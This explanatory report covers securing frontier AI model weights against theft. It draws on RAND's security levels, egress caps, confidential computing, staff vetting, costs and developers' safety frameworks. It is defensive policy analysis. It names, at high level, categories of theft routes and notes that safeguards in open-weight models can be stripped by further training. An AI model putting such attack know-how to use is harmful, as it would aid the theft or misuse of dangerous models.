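# Why strong protection of AI model weights has spread slowly among frontier developers

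## Model weights, the threat of theft and RAND's five security levels

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The model is a neural network, which consists of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each weight sets how strongly one unit acts on another. During training, the developer runs the network on enormous amounts of text, images and other data and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The final weights are stored in a file, which runs to terabytes for the largest models, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

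Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, mostly keep their model weights private and sell access to the models over the internet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all do this with their best models. If the weights were stolen, the developer would lose a commercial asset, and others could use a model that helps with weapons or cyberattacks without any supervision. Protecting the weights therefore also matters to people who have never dealt with these companies. Yet protection strong enough to hold off a foreign intelligence service has spread slowly among developers.

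### What a thief gains, and what the thief still needs

Most discussion of the problem starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), a non-profit American research institute. The report focuses on the weights because they are the product of all the expensive parts of building a model, including computing power, training data and improvements in method. Someone who steals the weights avoids the expense of building the model from scratch. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

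According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs two things. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). At four tokens to every three words, a million words would cost under $7. The other is the architecture, the structure of the network before training begins. Developers find it hard to keep secret because many of their engineers work with it daily, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weight file.

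A thief would also need engineers, although RAND does not list them. A model of a terabyte or more does not fit on one chip, so engineers have to split it across many and keep them working together. Running thousands of copies at once requires a data centre, while running a hacking tool for a single team requires far less hardware. A state or a large company could meet these needs without much trouble, but a lone criminal might do better to sell the file.

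Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's computers, where filters can block dangerous questions and staff can close the accounts of people who keep asking them. A thief who runs stolen weights elsewhere avoids these controls. Training also builds some safeguards into the weights themselves, but they offer little protection once an attacker can edit the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove these safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. The evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, giving users the same access a thief would have. Bengio and colleagues document that researchers have repeatedly removed the safeguards of such models with a little further training.

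### How weight theft differs from other losses

Misuse of the ordinary product is a smaller problem than theft, even when it succeeds. A customer who tricks a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer may get more like it until the developer notices. The developer can then ban the customer and fix the model for every user at once, but it can't fix a stolen copy.

A leak of customer data harms the people in the records, but the company can warn them, reset their passwords and tighten its systems. Nobody can recall stolen model weights once people have published or stored copies elsewhere, and the victims of whatever the model then helps to do may have no connection with the company. A serious breach also need not involve the theft of weights. Bengio and colleagues note an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems, but report no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December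 2025.

That clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that most of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public, and such intruders usually stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. RAND also counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered.

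Developers also need to protect their algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to train better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), notes that stolen weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", with no further research needed. A stolen training method can improve every later model the thief builds, so it may be worth more in the long run, but only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it.

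Model weights are among the secrets that an AI company has the best chance of protecting. Insights are harder to guard because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can reveal one in a conversation at a party. A weight file is large, so copying it takes time and leaves traces. The company can also keep the file on a limited number of servers and have most employees use the model through an interface that doesn't let them read the weights.

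### RAND's attackers and the levels that should stop them

For RAND's 2024 report, Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 specialists, including six national security officials and 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies. With the specialists' help, they sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. They then listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, and asked the specialists to rate how feasible each was for each class on a scale from 1 to 5. They also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. As a rule, they assigned a protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers had a feasibility score above 1 for the attack it counters.

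The 38 vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- stealing, guessing or misusing credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for instance through a forgotten extra copy of the weights
- attacks peculiar to AI, which include imitating a model by way of its outputs
- reaching isolated networks, or eavesdropping on signals and communications
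- physical intrusion
- tampering with suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion and planted job candidates

Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods against real organisations. Each category also offers a separate way to steal the weights, so a developer with excellent software security but careless hiring remains exposed. RAND rated eight of the 38 vectors as infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for one or both of the stronger two. A security team that plans only for criminals could leave all eight unguarded and still meet its own goals.

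The table gives each level with the attacker that defines it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same classes and budgets in 2026.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of one operation | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, or skilled groups with a low-priority target |
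| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money and real access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many foreign intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
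| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the strongest states care about most |

RAND defines a system at each level from SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its attacker. The SL5 definition requires only that someone could plausibly claim this of the system. In 2024, RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5.

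The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most in explaining why protection has spread slowly. SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, while SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop states. The main change from OC3 to OC4 is in the attacker's capabilities, since the budget for an attack rises only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3. A government can intercept communications, give its operatives legal cover and draw on a stock of software flaws unknown to the software's makers. It has also already paid for most of its tools, so one more operation costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer. RAND estimates that the most capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Stopping these operations takes measures well beyond normal corporate security, such as isolated storage and specialised hardware.

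RAND's level 3 includes protection against insiders, meaning employees, contractors or partners with legitimate access who steal or help to steal. RAND grouped them with crime syndicates because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures overlap only in part. This protection covers a resentful researcher who acts alone, but not one whom a foreign service has recruited, threatened or planted, because that researcher has the resources of a state behind them.

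The specialists largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed about fundamentals at the highest levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND offered its lists of measures as a guide for security teams and said it did not intend them as a complete standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) attempts to provide one for the highest level. Specialists could therefore check a developer's claim to have reached SL2 with fair agreement, but assessing a claim to have reached SL4 would depend much more on judgement.

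*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay Nevo wrote for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. RAND classifies attackers by what their operations can do, and measures this in people and money. If ten criminals with good AI tools came to match a hundred specialists without them, those criminals would belong in a higher class than their budget suggests, and a developer that had not improved its defences would meet a lower security level than before.

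### Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and diffusion

RAND's levels measure how strong a protection is, but they don't specify which models need it. Developers that do specify this use a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which protections it applies when it finds them. A capability threshold is the point at which the policy calls for stronger protection. Bengio and colleagues describe the logic as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make and use a biological or chemical weapon, then the developer will tighten security, restrict how people can use the model and monitor that use in real time.

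RAND's SL3 is easily confused with ASL-3, one of the "AI Safety Levels" by which Anthropic sorts its models. ASL-3 is a set of safeguards that applies once a model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, and it covers both the use of the model and the security of its weights. RAND's SL3 describes a system by the attacker it can stop, regardless of what the model can do.

A framework can link the two scales by naming the attacker the developer intends to stop once a model crosses a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's pledge to make theft extremely difficult for "non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". The commitment on non-state actors takes effect when the developer sees evidence of dangerous capability, but there is no date for extending it to state-level actors.

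Diffusion is the spread of a practice from the first developer that adopts it to its rivals. Companies copy what they can see a competitor doing, employees bring habits with them when they change jobs, and governments or customers sometimes ask all developers for what one already offers. Safety frameworks spread quickly in this way. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries committed to publishing frameworks of their own, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one during 2025. Practices more demanding than publishing a document have spread too. In 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

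There is no comparable record of protection against states. OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below level 3 in December 2026, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes Financial Times reporting.

Protection against states has lagged far behind practices that rivals copied within months, but this contrast is partly unfair to developers. A company can write a policy in weeks, while secure buildings and trustworthy hardware suppliers would probably take years, according to Bengio and colleagues. Copying a policy also does not in itself protect anything, and Bengio and colleagues point out that no standardised outside audit checks whether developers keep to their frameworks. But they also judge that coordinated effort could bring some security improvements fairly soon, so the time needed for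 buildings and suppliers cannot fully explain the delay. Ignorance of the danger is an even less likely explanation, since *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes companies recruiting former intelligence staff because they expect foreign spies.

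## What protection against state attackers requires and what it costs

RAND's benchmarks are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also has every control from SL1 to SL3. The controls up to SL2 are ordinary good practice, such as quick software updates, hardware login keys and a ban on keeping weights on laptops. SL3 requires changes to how employees work with a model, and SL4 and SL5 also require changes to chips, suppliers and buildings.

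| Control | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | A few centrally managed locations, on machines with no other use | Physically separate installations with a few defined connections | A completely isolated network, except for copies that serve users |
| Outbound data | Caps on some interfaces | One hardware cap on all connections of an installation | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, by any route |
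| Weights in use | Software interfaces that hide the weights | Encryption that only the chip can undo | Mathematical proof that key hardware works as designed |
| Suppliers | Security equal to the developer's own | Source-code audits of hardware, strict list of permitted software | In-house or extremely reliable sources only |
| People with access | Background checks, screening every six months | Continuous reliability programme, some monitoring | Supervision of everyone, without exception |
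| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

### Fewer copies and narrower access

Every extra copy of the weights is another target for theft. At SL3, a developer may keep separate copies for training, research and customer service, but researchers can't make their own. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy, and RAND would let no more than 20 people make one. These rules block two easy kinds of theft, in which a criminal group finds a copy on a forgotten server with weaker protection or an employee copies the file to a drive.

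SL3 also includes ways to use a model without reading its weights. The simplest is a set of functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes a customer's text and returns text. Checking them is hard because a function that returns a single weight is harmless if called once but leaks the whole model if called billions of times. Researchers who need more freedom can run any code they like next to the weights, as long as very little data comes out. RAND would limit this option to 100 people. For work on the weights themselves, it suggests a room of computers with no outside connection, limited to 50 people, where nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

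Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces ease the conflict, though they still slow researchers down somewhat.

A state may be able to break SL3's interfaces, because they are software. SL4 therefore puts the weights in a protected installation, which can be anything from one server to a whole data centre, and runs every connection through specialised hardware. This hardware accepts only a few simple requests, such as a request for an answer from the model, and cannot run arbitrary code. An attacker who has taken over the office network then has very little to attack. SL4 also imposes a delay of at least 24 hours on changes to the interface's code. Without the delay, someone who controlled several employees' computers could propose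 and approve a malicious change before anyone came to work.

### Limits on outbound data

A developer can also cap how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights. A written answer takes up only a few kilobytes and the weight file is far larger, so the cap can let answers out and still make it very slow to send out the weights. It slows a theft even if nobody notices it.

At SL3 the cap can apply to each researcher, which protects well against one insider but poorly against a state that has broken into the whole company. In one of RAND's examples, up to 50 accounts each have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month. One dishonest researcher would need 1,000 months, or more than 80 years, to leak a 1-terabyte file, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months. A thief may not need the whole file, because models can still perform decently with each weight rounded to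 four bits, and part of a model may provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to set limits as if the weights took up a tenth of their real size or less. At a tenth of the size, the 50 accounts could leak the model in two months.

SL4 closes this gap by capping the total amount of data that can leave the installation. Hardware enforces the cap, for example a cable that can't carry more data, so an attacker with full control of the software can't lift it. RAND tentatively suggests a cap of 5% of the weights' size per year. At that rate, leaking the whole file would take 20 years. Leaking a usable tenth of it would take two years, and by then the developer would probably have a better model.

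The cap is much harder to combine with a popular product. For a 1-terabyte model, a 5% cap allows 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 8 billion words of plain text, which is 80 words each for 100 million users. A developer could run many installations with a cap on each, but it would then have to guard a copy of the model at every one. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this control. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. These figures suggest that a cap as low as 5% is compatible with normal work when a company uses the model only for its own research, but very harmful to a mass-market chatbot.

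For a model of this size, SL5's limit of 50 gigabytes a month is looser than SL4's cap. SL5's isolated network relies more on procedure: data rarely leaves, several people review and approve each transfer, and no single storage device can hold more than a hundredth of the weights.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* combines the two approaches. It describes an isolated research network containing smaller "weight enclaves", which hold the weights behind a hardware cap on outgoing data. To stay under the cap, a developer can process results inside the enclave and send out only what people need, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. The draft gives no figure for the cap, and it warns that the method fails unless the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

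### Encryption in use and trust in suppliers

A developer can encrypt weights in storage and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them, and anyone who controls the server might then be able to copy them. Confidential computing addresses this by decrypting the weights only inside a sealed area of the hardware. The key never leaves that area, which runs only code that the developer has audited and signed. A dishonest administrator, an employee of the cloud provider or a hacker who has taken over the rest of the machine would see only encrypted data.

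RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step, though in 2024 the technology for AI chips was not ready for everyday use. More than 20 experts ranked it fourth in importance among all the measures considered in *AI Security Priorities*. But the sealed area has weaknesses that a state could exploit. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code, and makers of commercial chips do not claim that their products stop physical attacks. Current designs also have no defence against an attacker who combines permitted operations to leak the weights.

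Confidential computing also requires trust in whoever made the chip, so supplier checks become stricter at each level. At SL3, any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the developer itself. This stops a criminal group from getting in through a poorly protected software contractor, for example. A state can do more, including planting a flaw in a component before delivery, so at SL4 RAND recommends auditing the source code of all hardware on the developer's devices. It identified network cards and AI chips as a particularly large gap.

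Popular software platforms for building AI models present a similar problem, because they rely on so many outside components that RAND doubted they would pass a strict review. Developers would have to put great effort into securing these platforms or write their own. At SL5, a developer must make its own hardware and software or buy them from an extremely reliable source. No AI developer could do this quickly on its own, because it would have to replace suppliers that the whole industry depends on.

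### Staff, buildings and testing

Screening at SL3 is meant to catch a resentful or bribed employee before a theft. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of these cases, colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Developers therefore also train staff to report such signs. SL4 follows the US Personnel Reliability Program, which the military uses to check people who work with nuclear weapons, to guard against people recruited by foreign intelligence services. RAND adds vetting of investors, since a state could also put pressure on a company through its owners. At SL5 it adds bodyguards or similar protection for executives and others with sensitive access.

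A private company can't fully copy government vetting. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sorts jobs into five tiers and requires employees to fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. The company may check the form only against sources that private firms can lawfully use, so a spy with a clean public record might pass. To compensate, the draft requires two authorised people to be present in the most sensitive areas at all times, so that a single insider can't act unobserved. It leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5 and whether laws in states such as California and Illinois would allow the necessary monitoring.

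Physical protection at SL3 is meant to stop burglars and insiders. At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints separate the machines from any public space, and guards frequently sweep the premises for intruders. SL4 adds protection against espionage equipment. The weights need at least their own room, phones stay outside, and technicians remove microphones, speakers and wireless parts from the machines, because researchers have shown that malware can send data out of an isolated computer as sound or radio waves.

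Even without such software, electronic equipment gives off signals that a well-equipped spy can read from a distance. SL5 counters this with shielding and deliberate noise. The SL5 draft specifies rooms with continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows except where safety codes require them, and metal enclosures around the racks that hold the weights. The enclosures must reduce the power of radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

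Outside testing shows whether all this works. RAND's SL3 testers are an elite team with a large budget. They have the system's design and code and an employee's login details, so they can imitate an insider as well as a hacker. They test each layer of defence as if every other layer had already failed, and one broken layer counts as a failure of the whole system. A state with a stock of unknown software flaws might break several layers at once, so the number of layers doubles at SL4 and again at SL5. SL4 testers must also have a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services. Between visits, a program inside the installation keeps trying to reach the internet, and if it succeeds, the developer knows that the isolation has failed.

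### How long the work takes

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a developer could complete most of the urgent measures in about a year if it prioritised them. These include moving all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, hardening the interfaces, starting an insider-threat programme and hiring outside testers. Most of these measures belong to SL3. The paper also lists confidential computing, but describes it as harder than the rest.

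The report suggested that defences against the strongest states (SL5) would take perhaps five years, or until 2029 for a developer that began when it came out. It gave no estimate for SL4 as a whole. SL4 probably takes longer than the lower levels, because it needs special hardware and rooms, but less time than SL5, because it doesn't need a completely isolated network.

In 2024, RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The main obstacle was internet access. A developer can disconnect a research network, but a model that serves customers has to stay online, and no product on the market could protect such a system against a determined state. RAND recommended a new device modelled on hardware security modules, which use encryption keys to sign or decrypt data without releasing the keys. The AI version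 would hold the weights and release only the model's answers. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* still listed designing and building such a device among the field's ten most important tasks.

In *Security* (2025), a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart, who co-leads an effort to make SL5 possible, said that SL5 would require coordination between industry and government, unlike SL4 and below. If that is right, developers do not need to wait for a national programme to protect themselves against most state operations, though they would still depend on their suppliers.

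### The SL5 Standard and a proposed national sprint

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025. Its participants include decision-makers from AI companies, national security officials, data centre operators and chip suppliers, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's page at the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. They want American developers to have the option of SL5, a more modest goal than reaching SL5 itself. A developer would prepare the slow parts in advance and could then switch to full protection within three to six months of deciding to. Until then, it could keep working much as before.

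The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, dated March 2026, sets 2028 or 2029 as the time by which this option should exist. It covers only requirements that take years and leaves most of the others to later versions. This order makes sense because a developer can quickly change who has a password, but some parts of the system can't be added once the rest is finished:

- **Chips.** The security features have to be in the design before the chip maker finalises it for manufacturing. A customer who asks later has to wait for another generation.
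- **Buildings.** Shielding works only if it encloses the whole space, including the points where pipes and power cables enter. The draft wants it built in from the start as far as practicable.
- **Network layout.** Each weight enclave has to fit within one facility. A developer that has spread its training across several distant sites may find that its methods no longer work.
- **People.** The top tier requires interviews, continuous monitoring and a staff of investigators, and a company can't assemble these in the week it discovers a dangerous capability.

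The target date is uncertain because developers control only part of the work. The draft leaves open whether suitable chips will be available in time and whether any encrypted long-distance link can withstand a state attacker, even with two encryption devices from different makers in series. If no link can, sites would have to exchange large files on physical media.

The draft is written mainly for a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. At that stage, the company would profit more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, and could more easily accept keeping it offline. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, without a change of course, SL5 will probably come too late for that stage. In her talk, Thiergart left open whether a developer could run a model for users at SL5 at all.

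In a 2025 essay for IFP, Nevo proposes that the US government build much of what is missing. The White House would coordinate the military, intelligence and science agencies in a two-to-three-year national sprint to develop secure hardware and software, better staff screening and shared services such as realistic attack exercises. Nevo proposes three stages for the buildings. A feasibility study would first examine whether existing sites could be converted. Small pilot facilities would follow. They could run models but not train them from scratch, and one could house a model in an emergency if it was found to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale data centres would come last. The government would own them and companies would help run them, much like the US national laboratories.

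The essay and the Task Force both suggest having the tools ready so that a developer or an agency can decide later whether a particular model needs them. This avoids much of the argument about slowing AI down, but somebody still has to pay for buildings and chips that may go partly unused.

### What is known about the money

Only one public cost figure appears to exist. Nevo's 2025 essay for IFP put full-scale SL5 facilities at "tens of billions", presumably of dollars, without a breakdown. This overstates the cost of security when compared with the cost of developing a leading model, which is on the order of a hundred times smaller, because the figure covers data centres that could also train and run models, and a developer would need data centres anyway. The useful figure would be the extra cost of a secure data centre over an ordinary one of the same size, and nobody seems to have published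 it.

No public cost estimate exists for SL3 or SL4 either, or for converting an existing site, redesigning a chip or vetting a workforce. RAND says only that cost and effort rise significantly from level to level, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* contains no prices. Little public evidence therefore supports claims that strong protection is unaffordable, or that it is cheap.

RAND's staffing levels allow a rough estimate of one part of the cost. SL3 requires a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger, and SL4 requires about 100 people. At an assumed $500,000 per specialist per year, a team of 100 would cost $50 million a year. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model could afford that. A developer with more than 2,000 employees would already need over 100 people for SL3, so SL4 would mainly add a need for rare skills.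 At least ten team members must have first-hand experience with state-level attacks, and some must be able to find unknown flaws in widely used software.

Much of the useful work is also cheap compared with new hardware. In the expert ranking in *AI Security Priorities*, the six most cost-effective measures were shared guidance, specifications for testing, response plans, a risk framework, threat analysis and information sharing. These require no new chips or buildings, but none would be enough on its own to stop a state attacker. The publication also describes other measures that a single company could not justify commercially.

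### Dependence on cloud and chip suppliers

Developers can't always shorten the delays by spending more, because other companies own much of what has to change. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet SL4, although a cloud provider might offer a special service that did. A developer that rents its computing power doesn't control the provider's walls, guards or network cards, so it must either move to a different building or persuade the provider to change them.

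Chip makers have even more influence over the schedule. They decide which security features go into the next generation years before anyone can buy it, and most of their customers don't need protection from a foreign intelligence service. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes a partial workaround. A developer could combine many small operations into larger blocks of code, verify that these leak nothing, and allow only those blocks to run. This would prevent some attacks without the chip maker's help, but it would complicate the developer's software and would not protect a chip that a thief can open and probe.

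Thiergart doubted that there was time to bring the whole hardware supply chain to the United States. She also thought that government clearances were too slow for an industry with so many foreign engineers, and that few of those engineers would move to a remote data centre. More money would help with some of these problems, for instance by paying for secure city offices with encrypted links to the data centre, but it could not speed up the arrival of a chip that its maker had not yet designed.

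### One control from decision to operation

Suppose a developer with a 1-terabyte model on rented servers decides to move every copy to two dedicated sites. It would first have to find the copies, which may be on research servers, in backups and in several cloud regions. Thiergart said in 2025 that some researchers still had weights on their own laptops. The search needs only the developer's own staff, and it improves security even if the rest of the plan fails.

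The security team then asks each group what it does with the weights. Customer service only needs to send text to the model and receive text back. People who fine-tune the model can use a restricted interface, while those who study its inner workings may need to work in the isolated room. Engineers have to rewrite many tools, because popular debugging and research software is designed for full access to the weights. This may take months, but they can do it while the old servers are still running.

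Next, the developer needs the sites. At SL4, it could ask its cloud provider for separate rooms, guards and connections with limits enforced by hardware. At SL5, it would need shielded buildings and chips with the right security features, so it would need to have approached the chip maker years earlier. This stage takes most of the calendar time, and the developer's security team can do little to shorten it. Meanwhile, the developer can vet the people who will work at the sites, and outside testers can attack each site before it counts as secure.

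Loading the weights into the first site is fairly easy, because the cap applies only to outgoing data. Sending a copy from there to the second site would take 20 years over a connection limited to 5% of the file per year, so under the rules of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, staff would carry it on encrypted physical media. The developer then has to delete all the old copies, because a thief could steal one left on a forgotten server without breaking into the new sites.

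Once the sites are running, routine work takes longer. New code for the enclave needs testing and a digital signature before it can run. At SL5, an engineer is not allowed to plug in an outside device to diagnose a failed machine, even if customers have to wait. The developer faces its hardest choice if the next model needs more chips than the two sites can hold. It must then either wait for more secure space or train its most valuable model somewhere less protected.

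## What frontier developers have promised about weight security

Secure chips and shielded buildings take years to prepare, so a developer has to start on them before it knows that a model will need them. A public promise to stop state attackers by a certain year would give a company a reason to place its orders now, and outsiders could check its progress. Frontier developers have published many promises about weight security since 2023, and most of the controls they describe are sensible. But the promises mostly concern criminals and insiders, and the few that cover state attackers have no date.

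### From the White House to twelve published policies

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs require it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. They also agreed to keep the weights in a suitably secure environment, though each company could decide what counted as suitable.

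At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and repeated, in almost the same words, the promise to protect unreleased weights. Their agreement listed security controls for these weights as an example of what a framework should include. Four more companies joined later.

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve such policies by March 2025, eleven of which covered weight security. The exception was the policy from Naver, a South Korean internet company. When METR updated the survey in December 2025, it found the same eleven.

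This count is weak evidence of how strong the protection is. The Seoul text practically instructed companies to mention the subject, and METR recorded only whether a policy did so, so a single sentence counts as much as a detailed appendix. Two of the eleven policies, from Cohere and Nvidia, had no capability thresholds, so a more dangerous model would not automatically call for stronger protection. Cohere's policy is mainly about risks to its business customers, such as malware and discriminatory outputs. In December, Amazon, xAI and Cohere all covered weight security but did not commit to halting development if a dangerous capability appeared before the protections were ready.

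None of the twelve companies is Chinese, although Zhipu AI signed at Seoul and two other Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later. These developers may still have rules of their own, since METR also left out IBM and Samsung, which have similar documents. Several leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so a promise to keep those weights secret would make no sense.

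### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind has been the most specific about how strong protection should be. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of a document that first appeared in May 2024, attaches a RAND level to each of its main capability thresholds:

- **SL2+** for a model that could add to severe harm by helping people with low or medium resources to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The same level applies to severe harm from cyberattacks and from large-scale manipulation.
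- **SL3** for a model that has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate.
- **SL4** for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

SL2+ is Google's own addition to RAND's scale, which adds to SL2 measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. These may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks, round-the-clock incident response and test attacks that imitate advanced hacking groups. RAND would place such attackers at SL3, so SL2+ covers much of the difference between SL2 and SL3. However, Google lists measures to prevent "unilateral access", which would stop one person from getting at the weights alone, only at SL3. This omission is important because requiring a second person's approval would stop a dishonest engineer even if the insider-risk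 team had not noticed them.

Google argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with biological weapons have limited or moderate resources, and are unlikely to be as good at stealing weights as a group in RAND's class OC3. This argument holds only if the people who steal the weights are also the ones who use them. A better-equipped group could steal the weights and publish or sell them, and a small terrorist cell could then run the model without stealing it.

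Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that can aid cyberattacks. It still recommends SL2+, reasoning that defenders can automate their work too and society can adapt, so higher security would probably not justify "the resulting costs to innovation". It argues similarly about models that speed up AI research. Google expects the speed-up to come from models combined with tools and workflows, so the weights alone are less valuable and the case for very burdensome protection is weaker. It thinks exceptional security is justified only when a model can replace a whole research team. For most thresholds, Google has considered state attackers and decided that stopping them would slow research too much.

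Even these levels are recommendations to the whole field. Google can treat a model as an acceptable risk without reaching the recommended level if it judges its existing security adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models. It can do the same if it concludes that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. If a Google model called for SL4 but its closest rivals kept comparable models at SL3, Google could stay at SL3 and still follow its framework, and each rival could use the same reasoning about Google.

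There is a good argument for this clause. If two models are equally dangerous, a thief will take the less protected one, so extra security at one company does little for the public. Google says its recommendations will be of limited use unless every frontier developer adopts them. The argument is much weaker for a company that is clearly ahead, because a thief can't get an equally capable model elsewhere.

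Timing is a further problem. Google may start preparing when a model reaches an "alert threshold", a test result that warns of an approaching capability threshold. But it may also wait until the model crosses the capability threshold before choosing specific measures. That could work for SL2+, which consists largely of staff and procedures, but is less likely to work for SL4, which needs special hardware and rooms. The SL3 threshold also comes late, because Google defines it by an acceleration that has already happened, and a thief would have had good reason to steal the model during that acceleration.

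Google also adopted RAND's goals without its lists of measures. This is reasonable, since RAND offered the lists only as a guide, but it leaves outsiders with no list of controls for checking a claim of SL3.

### OpenAI's controls without a RAND level

OpenAI describes its protection by listing controls. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous models into two classes, High and Critical. A model is High if, for example, it could help a novice make a known biological weapon, automate cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or help every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. OpenAI says that it will require the following for such models:

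- analysis of how outsiders and insiders might attack, with regular updates
- several layers of defence, including physical security, separated networks and encryption
- access only for people who need it, with strong login checks and regular reviews
- reviews of code and suppliers, and approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure
- continuous monitoring, with staff on call at all hours, and simulated attacks
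- checks by outside auditors

RAND's lists up to SL3 contain many of the same items as OpenAI's, but RAND attaches numbers to some of them, such as a limit of 20 people who may copy the weights. Without a number, one company could let 30 people read its weights and another 3,000, and both could say that they limit access to those who need it. OpenAI mentions external and internal adversaries but doesn't indicate how capable they are. It is also a little unclear how binding OpenAI's list is, because it appears in an appendix that the company introduces as illustrative.

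OpenAI set a stricter rule for Critical models: it would halt further development until it had specified the safeguards and security controls that such a model needs. A model has Critical cyber capability, for example, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

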